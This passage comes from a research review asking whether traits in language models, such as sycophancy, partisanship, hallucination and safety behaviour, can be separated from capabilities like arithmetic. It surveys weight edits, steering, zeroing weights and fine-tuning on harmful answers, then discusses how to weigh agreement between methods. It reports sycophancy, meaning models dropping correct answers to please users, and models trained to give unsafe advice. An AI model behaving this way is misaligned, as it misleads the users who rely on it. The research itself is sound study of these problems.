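In the last row, all three methods raised Qwen's sycophancy from 4 to about 90, which makes their effects on a real skill roughly comparable. GSM8K accuracy fell by 14.7 points with weight arithmetic, 2.8 with steering and 1.1 with the training-free edit, so most of the loss from weight arithmetic came from the method, not from sycophancy. In Llama, weight arithmetic raised sycophancy from 4 to 87 with no loss of accuracy. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so if an edit changes the outcome on a fifth of them, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 2.4 points either way. Both models can apparently become very sycophantic while losing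 at most a few points of accuracy on arithmetic.

Hallucination brought larger losses, of about 4 to 41 points. Some of this loss may come from the model staying in character. MMLU scores fell by at most a little over one point in these tests, except for a 5-point drop when weight arithmetic strengthened hallucination in Llama.

To suppress traits, Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of each intervention and used prompts that elicit the trait. Weight arithmetic cut Llama's hallucination score from 98 to 3, but it also cut the model's GSM8K accuracy to 0.3%. The training-free edit cut the hallucination score to 2 and left GSM8K accuracy at 78.5%. Llama still scored 64% on MMLU after weight arithmetic, so it had probably stopped writing answers that could be scored on GSM8K, perhaps by declining to commit to one. Perin and colleagues had tuned the intervention's strength for increasing the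 trait, and it may have been much too high for suppressing it.

These figures may understate how well weight arithmetic can work, because Perin and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method. They also didn't check whether the edited models were sycophantic while doing maths. Word problems offer little opportunity for flattery, so the edits may have had less effect there than on the questions used to measure sycophancy.

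### Zeroing a thousand weights

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the weights behind factual sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one. For each weight w in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they calculated

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the model's loss on its own sycophantic answers. This estimates how much the loss would rise if w were zero, so a high score marks a weight that supports sycophancy. They excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million.

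Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and with new wording, while scores for reading comprehension, factual recall and coding stayed close to their original levels. This is good evidence that sycophancy and the capabilities tested depend on partly separate components. Like Izawa and colleagues' test of attention heads, it shows only half of a double dissociation, because it doesn't show that those capabilities can be reduced without changing sycophancy.

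But the edited models also became worse at accepting correct answers from experts, reference works and tools. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using claims from reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. For comparison, repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, while two random sets of 1,000 weights out of billions would share almost none.

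Accepting a good correction is a capability in the sense used here, because the resulting answer is right or wrong. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would miss the damage. Still, two-thirds of the weights were not shared. The search protected neutral answers but not useful corrections, and protecting both might have reduced the side effect.

Newer models show a similar pattern in their behaviour. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%, and Opus 5 was less likely to change its answer even when it should have.

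### Whether safety has its own subspace

The clearest negative result is about safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Safety behaviour is only an analogue of perspective, since a model can refuse a request without answering from any particular viewpoint, but we can likewise ask whether it can be separated from the model's capabilities.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model, which was further trained to be helpful and harmless. They split this difference into rank-one terms using a singular value decomposition. The output directions of the k largest terms span the candidate safety subspace. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ projects onto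 the subspace. They also built subspaces from models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses.

They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace:

W = W_aligned + PΔ.

The subspace tested retained about the same share of the updates from harmful training and maths training. A subspace specific to safety should preserve more of the effect of harmful training. The top directions preserved more of both the gain on GSM8K and the rise in harmfulness than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that subspaces that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, because any update along these directions has a large effect.

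The advantage over random directions was sometimes small. With three-quarters of the directions kept in Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two kinds of random control. In the smallest Qwen model, one control did slightly better than the top directions.

Removing the subspace didn't isolate the harm either. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B on a mixture of four-fifths maths and one-fifth harmful answers raised its GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. When the researchers removed the part of such updates that lay in the candidate subspace, the maths gains and the harmfulness shrank together.

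To look for a safety subspace, researchers measured how much the main directions of different weight updates overlapped, using the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. The harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, which it partly undoes.

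Perspective and capabilities could still be separable despite this result, because the measure compares only the directions that updates write to. In the notation above, the updates ac₁ᵀ and ac₂ᵀ both write to the direction a, so their overlap is 1. But c₁ might respond only to harmful requests and c₂ only to maths problems. Deleting everything along a would then remove both effects, while deleting only ac₁ᵀ would leave the maths intact. The maths and harmful updates also came from further training of the same model, which could make them overlap regardless of what the training taught. Comparing updates from two harmless datasets, such as maths and cooking, would show how much overlap to expect from training alone.

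Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct subspace in activations either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. But their method compares the directions in which activations vary most, and a probe can detect a property from a direction in which they vary little.

### How far a trained persona spreads

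Fine-tuning can also show whether a persona is tied to the subject a model learned it on. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. They trained the unsafe models on answers about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY. They trained the sycophantic models on legal or medical answers.

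How often a model showed the persona on its training subject predicted how often it did so elsewhere:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

Here p is the share of responses that show the persona, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations from 50% on a normal curve. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions will also give them to about 50% of DIY questions. When the rate on medical questions is 50%, the DIY rate is about 31%.

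For each pair of subjects, a single line fitted all five models well (R² of about 0.9 or more). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate for unsafe advice (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94). Changing the learning rate or the amount of training mostly moved models along the line, so the persona spread less only when the models learned it less well.

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, the slope for unsafe advice from medicine to DIY was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. Steering vectors for unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B, but their slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where a vector best produces a trait is therefore a poor guide to how training that layer will spread the trait.

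A model that learns to give bad medical advice and then also gives bad DIY advice has learned more than false medical claims. This suggests that the persona is partly separate from subject knowledge, but the experiments did not measure capability. The researchers discarded an evaluation if at least a quarter of the responses were incoherent or repetitive, and a model could lose much of its ability to do arithmetic and still pass that filter.

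### Partisanship before and after post-training

Training can also change how much of a viewpoint a model expresses. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into an assistant (the Instruct model). Tam gave both versions 84 prompts and projected their layer-18 activations onto the partisan direction from the congressional tweets.

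The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39. The Instruct model's outputs were also more neutral. For example, the base model continued the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model described the organisation from the outside.

Tam then steered both models along sparse-autoencoder features for partisan rhetoric. The base model described federal diversity programmes as "a joke" when steered with an anti-Biden feature and as a moral imperative with a progressive one. The Instruct model described them neutrally both times. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output.

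Tam found the partisan direction in the Instruct model, and it is less certain that the same direction existed in the base model. As Tam acknowledges, the base model's scores on this axis may not measure partisanship, and finding out would require training a probe on the base model. The Instruct model's narrower range of scores might also have a cause unrelated to politics. If Tam used the usual chat format for the Instruct model, every prompt would have ended with the same tokens, which could make the activations more alike in every direction.

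"Severs" is also too strong. In earlier work, Tam changed the Instruct model's stance by steering along the full partisan direction. At the same strength, that direction moves the partisan score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature does, so the connection may only have weakened.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) similarly found that post-training raised the share of neutral answers to political questions from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma-3-12B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen2.5-14B. When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, the models' stances were at least as consistent after post-training as before.

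Internal structure and behaviour can diverge in other cases too. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that weight edits that build steering into a model survive further fine-tuning, even in runs where the steered behaviour disappears. So a model may keep the direction for a viewpoint after its output becomes neutral. Tam ran no capability benchmarks, and comparing both versions on the same benchmarks would not have isolated the effect of viewpoint, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions.

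### Which results bear on capability

| Study | What changed | Capability measured | Bearing on separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perin and colleagues | Three traits, through weight edits | MMLU, GSM8K | In favour for sycophancy and evil, unclear for hallucination |
| Shapira and colleagues | Sycophancy, by zeroing weights | Standard benchmarks, accepting corrections | In favour on the benchmarks, against on corrections |
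| Ponkshe and colleagues | Safety behaviour and maths skill, through fine-tuning | GSM8K | Against, for the subspaces they tested |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Unsafe advice and sycophancy, through fine-tuning | None | None |
| Tam | Partisan expression, through post-training | None | None |

The positive results are stronger evidence than the negative one. A single edit that makes a model sycophantic without harming its arithmetic is enough to show that sycophancy and arithmetic can be separated in that model. The negative result shows only that one family of subspaces failed to separate safety from skill, and other methods could still succeed. But the positive results are about character traits, and the one study here on political viewpoint did not measure capabilities.

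## How to weigh agreement between methods

Steering, capping, removing attention heads and editing weights have each, in some cases, changed a trait while a benchmark score stayed steady. Four such results are not much more convincing than one if the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Why agreement can count as evidence

According to Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), scientists have long used several methods to "triangulate" on a single phenomenon. Methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same false result. The biologist Richard Levins made a similar argument about simplified models in 1966 (quoted in Schupbach). If models with different simplifications give similar results, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Levins called truth "the intersection of independent lies", and his argument fails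 if the models are not independent.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed applying this idea by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Different methods should agree about the same trait, but measures of different traits should not correlate merely because they share a method. Li and colleagues' six states may have this second problem, since their differences of means shared one large component that may only have signalled a modified prompt.

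A calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose perspective and capability are initially equally likely to be separate or not. Three methods are used to test this, and each has a 0.8 chance of indicating that they are separate if they are, and a 0.4 chance if they are not. All three results indicate that they are separate.

| Sources of error | Chance of three positive results if separation is real | Chance if it is not | Probability of separation |
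|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0.89 |
| Wholly shared | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Even chance of either | 0.656 | 0.232 | 0.74 |

When the methods wholly share a source of error, the second and third results add nothing to the first. The last row averages the chances in the rows above it, which gives 0.656/(0.656 + 0.232) = 0.74. This is below the midpoint of 0.89 and 0.67 because methods that share an error agree more often, so three positive results raise the probability that the errors are shared from 0.5 to about 0.68.

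A conflicting result matters a lot when the methods are independent. With two positive results and one negative, the probability of separation would be only 0.57. One good test can also replace several weak ones. If a test had the same 0.8 chance of detecting real separation but only a 0.1 chance of a false positive, a single positive result would raise the probability to 0.89.

### What the methods have in common

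Many of the experiments use the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some also use the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Izawa and colleagues and Perin and colleagues scored traits with it, and Zeng, Emami and Choi note in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) that Anthropic did too. If GPT-4.1-mini scores an exaggerated writing style as a change of character, all three sets of results will contain the same error.

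Methods can also agree because they use the same examples. A probe and a difference of means computed from the same congressional tweets could both pick up the parties' favourite topics. Steering along either direction would then change which topics the model writes about, and all three methods would appear to agree about partisanship. Using the same layer can cause a similar problem, because any peculiarity of that layer affects every measurement made there.

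Most of the methods also assume that straight directions capture the relevant structure, so several could be wrong in the same way if that assumption fails. In Wurgaft and colleagues' grid of words, for example, the rows and columns looked entangled only under straight-line steering. Several studies also rely on MMLU, and they could all miss the same damage, since Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores could hold steady while a model's writing became incoherent.

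The most serious shared weakness may be that some interventions barely acted during the capability test. This was the case with Feng and colleagues' system, Lu and colleagues' capping, and Siu and colleagues' conditional steering. These experiments might show no loss of capability even if the trait and the skill were completely entangled. If the result would be the same either way, it leaves the probability of separation at 0.5, no matter how many studies repeat it.

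### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they use brain injuries to work out which mental functions are separate. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one function and spares another. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses the example of a damaged knee to explain why this is weak evidence that the functions are separate. A patient may be able to walk but not run because running demands more of the knee, not because walking and running use separate systems.

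Most evidence about traits and benchmarks is a single dissociation. If a model becomes sycophantic and its MMLU score stays the same, that may only be because choosing between four options is the less demanding task. Raj's arithmetic scores fit this explanation, since they fell much further than the multiple-choice scores.

A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with reading problems. One could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The knee explanation doesn't work here, because neither task is harder for both patients.

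Some apparent double dissociations are weaker evidence because a single resource could explain them. Suppose patient A scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but A outscores B on both. This could happen if A has more of the resource and task 1 depends on it more than task 2 does. Ruling out this explanation requires each patient to outscore the other on one task.

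### Plaut's network

Even a strong double dissociation does not prove that two functions have separate modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a small neural network that mapped a word's spelling to its meaning and then its meaning to its pronunciation. The network had no separate modules for concrete words such as "cup" and abstract words such as "role".

Plaut damaged the network in two places. Removing connections from the spelling units mostly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which correct rough meanings, mostly harmed concrete words. Bullinaria explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words in this network, so they made more use of the clean-up units. Abstract words depended more on the direct route from spelling, though both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

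Bullinaria replies that this is mainly a disagreement about the word "module", since the two places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Malharin and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They trained ten copies of a simpler network on 80 words, made ten duplicates of each and removed connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Damage in one place therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes similar results in a single-mechanism network as the two tails of a bell curve.

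Chance effects of this kind should be smaller in large networks. Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations disappear as a network gets larger and each connection matters less. But researchers can reintroduce these effects by searching a language model for the components that show the largest differences. Kim and colleagues' models each had 1,024 attention heads. If a researcher disables them one at a time and reports only the head that most affects politics and the head that most affects arithmetic, she has selected extreme results that could be due to chance. Testing the chosen heads on new questions would protect against this.

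Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs other supporting evidence. A double dissociation is still more informative about separability than a single one. A developer who wants to change a model's politics without affecting its arithmetic may not care whether the parts responsible count as modules.

### Double dissociations in language models

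Researchers have already found this pattern between pairs of capabilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled the neurons most important for particular tasks in six models. Disabling language neurons reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

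The experiment shows that a double dissociation is possible in a language model, but both functions are capabilities, so it provides no direct evidence about perspective. The method of intervention also affects how widely a result applies. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models (2026)* compares disabling components with steering. The effects of disabling depended on the data used to train the classifier that selected the components, and steering generalised better to other tasks.

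### Perturbations of equal size

One intervention may harm a function more than another does simply because it is bigger. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) controlled for this by matching two interventions in size. One rotated a model's activations in a random direction, and the other changed their length.

To move an activation h by a distance δ, a change of length multiplies it by 1 ± δ/‖h‖. A rotation turns it by an angle

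θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

If an activation has length 20 and δ is 5, the first intervention changes its length to 15 or 25, and the second turns it by about 14 degrees. Vardhan and Teja applied these interventions to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. They measured its loss when predicting Wikipedia text and how often it preferred correct subject–verb agreement, as in "the dogs run" over "the dogs runs".

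| Intervention (δ = 5) | Increase in loss | Accuracy on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.5% |
| Rotation | 3.76 | 87.9% |
| Change of length | 0.70 | 69.1% |

Rotation damaged next-token prediction far more than changing the length did, but changing the length damaged agreement far more. The two interventions were matched in size at first, but by the final layer the rotated activations were about three times as far from their original values as the rescaled ones. This difference in size cannot explain why each intervention was worse on one measure, because if both measures depended only on the total disturbance, the more disruptive intervention would have been worse on both.

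The experiment also shows that a double dissociation can occur without separate parts, since every activation has both a direction and a length. The pattern may not hold in the models most persona researchers use. In TinyLlama, changing the length damaged next-token prediction about five times as much as a small rotation of equal size. TinyLlama rescales activations between layers with RMSNorm, as do the larger Llama and Qwen models, while Pythia uses a different method.

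The same approach could test whether a perspective can be separated from a skill. A researcher would compare a viewpoint vector with an arithmetic vector of equal length, and check whether the viewpoint vector has the larger effect on the model's politics and the arithmetic vector has the larger effect on its GSM8K score.

### The missing half of the test

Studies of persona and viewpoint have tested only half of a double dissociation. To weaken a trait, Izawa and colleagues removed attention heads and Shapira and colleagues zeroed weights, but neither group reduced a skill and checked whether the trait remained.

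The closest result on whether capabilities can be changed without changing the persona is discouraging. When Anthropic trained models on wrong maths answers, the models also developed bad traits. However, teaching a model to give wrong answers isn't the same as removing its ability to find right ones. The model might infer that it is supposed to be a character who misleads people. Disabling the components it uses for arithmetic would be a better test, because the model would get problems wrong without learning from examples of bad behaviour.

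Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, including nine "agentic" traits that sound close to capabilities, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented and aware of context. Both models showed all nine strongly without steering, and adding the vectors made little difference, perhaps because the scores were already near the top of the 100-point scale. Subtracting the vectors and measuring the effect on multi-step tasks could show whether these traits overlap with capabilities, but Zeng and colleagues only added vectors and did not use capability benchmarks.

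### Different vectors with the same effect

Two steering experiments can agree about a model's behaviour without finding the same thing inside it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector.

For a small enough intervention, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

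J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. As a simple example, suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. Steering by (1, 0) and by (1, 5) then gives identical outputs, although the cosine between the vectors is only 0.2.

The algebra is correct, but the number of such vectors in a real model is less clear. J can differ between prompts, so a vector with no effect on the output for one prompt might change the output for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inactive dimensions from how activations varied over 200 prompts, not from J itself. With 200 prompts, activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would look inactive regardless of how the model used them. A direction in which activations rarely vary might still strongly affect the output.

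They also tested the idea on five traits, including formality and agreeableness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector hardly changed how strongly the output showed the trait, with average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But the random vectors had length one. If the steering vector had length 10, adding a random vector that short would turn it by only about 6 degrees.

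When Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the output changed. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the output scores by 43.7 units, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the output more. In Qwen, the change from adding a vector was 0.67 to 0.73 times the change from replacing one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a move √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular one, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. The Qwen results therefore do not show that the added vectors were inactive. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that it was less sensitive to the perpendicular vectors.

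Another test compared each difference-of-means vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Many different vectors may have the same effect, but two vectors that both did very little would also give similar scores.

The experiments best support a weaker claim, that vectors can have similar effects on a trait score but different effects on the rest of the output. This possibility matters more for separability, because two groups of researchers could agree on how to produce a trait but disagree about how much doing so reduces capability, without either group being wrong.

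### Steering a task that cannot be read

Probing and steering can also disagree. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. Nadaf computed the vectors by subtracting average activations on prompts with incorrect examples from those on prompts with correct examples, across 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

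Nadaf used the logit lens to check whether the answer was readable. The lens converts an activation from any layer into next-token scores as if it came from the last layer, and unlike a probe, it needs no training. Nadaf counted a task as readable if, at some layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time. A task counted as steerable if the steered model was right more than 10% of the time.

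| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

In the most striking case, steering the base Llama model at layer 4 made it name the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found the right answer at most 5.6% of the time. For several tasks, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens worked best at layers 28 to 32. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than its answer.

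Part of the gap probably comes from how Nadaf scored the two methods. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, usually five tokens, but checked the logit lens only for the answer's first token as the next token. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so its failure there shows that the unsteered model was not about to produce that token. A model about to write "the city of Paris" would fail this test even though its output would contain the answer. A trained probe might also have revealed information that the logit lens did not, especially in early layers.

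The tasks are skills, not perspectives, but the result suggests that failing to read a viewpoint with one method doesn't show that the model lacks it or that steering will fail. For example, Zeng and colleagues couldn't extract an "evil" persona vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the necessary examples, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked in the original.

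### Comparing the main studies

| Study | Method | Property | Capability measured | Result | Assumption or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Probing and steering heads | Political viewpoint | None | Readable and steerable | Linear probes, one set of politicians |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Prompting | Political personas | None | Concepts rearranged, plain facts mostly unaffected | Linear axes and truth probes |
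| Zeng and colleagues | Steering | 53 traits | None | Varies by trait | Contrastive extraction, one judge |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Steering | Forecast of success | Maths, logic, coding, planning | No change | Same probe used to steer and to check |
| Li and colleagues | Steering | Self-assessed capability | GSM8K | Unclear | Only 16 questions in two of the models |
| Raj | Steering | Seven behaviours | Three multiple-choice tests, GSM8K | Small losses on most, larger on GSM8K | One straight direction per behaviour |
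| Siu and colleagues | Five steering methods | Harmfulness, hallucination, bias | ARC-Challenge, GPQA | Little change | Disruptive settings filtered out |
| Lu and colleagues | Capping | Distance from default role | Four benchmarks | No loss | Little to correct during the tests |
| Izawa and colleagues | Steering and removing heads | Six traits | MMLU, IFEval | Mostly spared | MMLU missed incoherent writing |
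| Perin and colleagues | Steering and weight edits | Three traits | MMLU, GSM8K | Depends on method and trait | Trait not checked during maths |
| Shapira and colleagues | Zeroing weights | Sycophancy | Standard benchmarks, accepting corrections | First spared, second harmed | Search protected only neutral answers |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Projecting weight updates | Safety behaviour | GSM8K | Both changed together | Linear subspaces |

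The separation of sycophancy from capabilities has the most independent support. Raj, Perin and colleagues, and Shapira and colleagues changed sycophancy by steering, editing weights and zeroing weights, and they measured it in different ways. All three found little loss on knowledge tests in at least some settings. But the studies shared two model families, and knowledge tests may be the easy tasks in this comparison.

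The studies' results differ on arithmetic. Raj found an average loss of about 10 points on GSM8K, whereas Perin and colleagues found that ordinary steering for sycophancy lowered scores by 1.7 points in Llama and 2.8 in Qwen. Both studies used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Raj's average also covers two other models and six other behaviours, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the larger loss is easier to doubt because Raj used only 64 questions. Running Raj's settings on the whole GSM8K test would help to resolve the disagreement.

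The studies also seem to disagree about where in a model a perspective is located. Cintas and colleagues found that personas were furthest apart in the last third of the layers. But steering worked best around the middle layers in three of the four models Raj tested, and it hardly worked in the last 11 layers of the Llama-2 model Kim and colleagues used.

These findings are compatible, because the residual stream carries information forward after the model has used it. Suppose layer 10 writes a viewpoint into the stream and layers 12 to 20 use it to choose an argument. A probe could still read the viewpoint at layer 30, but changing it there would be too late to affect the argument. A small angle between viewpoint and arithmetic directions at layer 30 would therefore be weak evidence of how steering at layer 14 affects arithmetic. Researchers who want to compare the two methods need to measure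 the angle at the layer they steer.

### A stronger test

A better experiment could start with political viewpoint, since no study in the table both changed it and measured a benchmark skill. Two groups would build separate sets of contrasting examples. One might use politicians' statements about immigration and guns, and the other might prompt for liberal and conservative answers about taxes and healthcare. Each group would extract a direction and show that this direction changes the model's views on the other group's topics. If both directions then had the same effect on arithmetic, a quirk of one dataset would be unlikely to explain the result.

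The researchers would also check that the viewpoint was active during the capability test. After the model solved each word problem, they could ask it a political question with the intervention still on. If its answers had not shifted by at least an amount fixed in advance, a steady arithmetic score would not count as evidence of separation.

Researchers could run the same benchmarks with shuffled-label and disruption-matched control vectors like Raj's. Measuring how the controls affect arithmetic as well as behaviour would show whether the political vector does more harm than other disturbances of the same size.

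Researchers should also decide in advance how large a capability loss they need to rule out, and the test has to be large enough to do so. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so the measured effect of a harmless intervention that changes a fifth of the outcomes has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If researchers accept separation only when they can rule out a 3-point loss with 95% confidence, this intervention would pass about 79% of the time. If they had to rule out a 1-point loss, it would pass only about 20% of the time, and raising that to 90% would take about 17,000 questions.

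Finally, they would intervene in both directions. After changing the viewpoint and testing arithmetic, they would disable neurons that matter for arithmetic and test the viewpoint. They would choose the neurons using one set of problems and measure the drop in arithmetic accuracy on another. That drop would need to be large, say 20 points, while the model's political answers stayed within their own fixed margin. Repeating both interventions with several samples of training examples would show whether the pattern is typical or comes from one lucky choice of neurons.

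An intervention that truly lowers the score by 3 points or more would pass the arithmetic part of this test at most 5% of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass would raise the probability that the true loss is below 3 points to about 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the three independent but weaker results. The 0.94 accounts only for chance variation in the questions. The test also includes separate datasets, controls and a second model family to catch errors that adding more questions would not remove.
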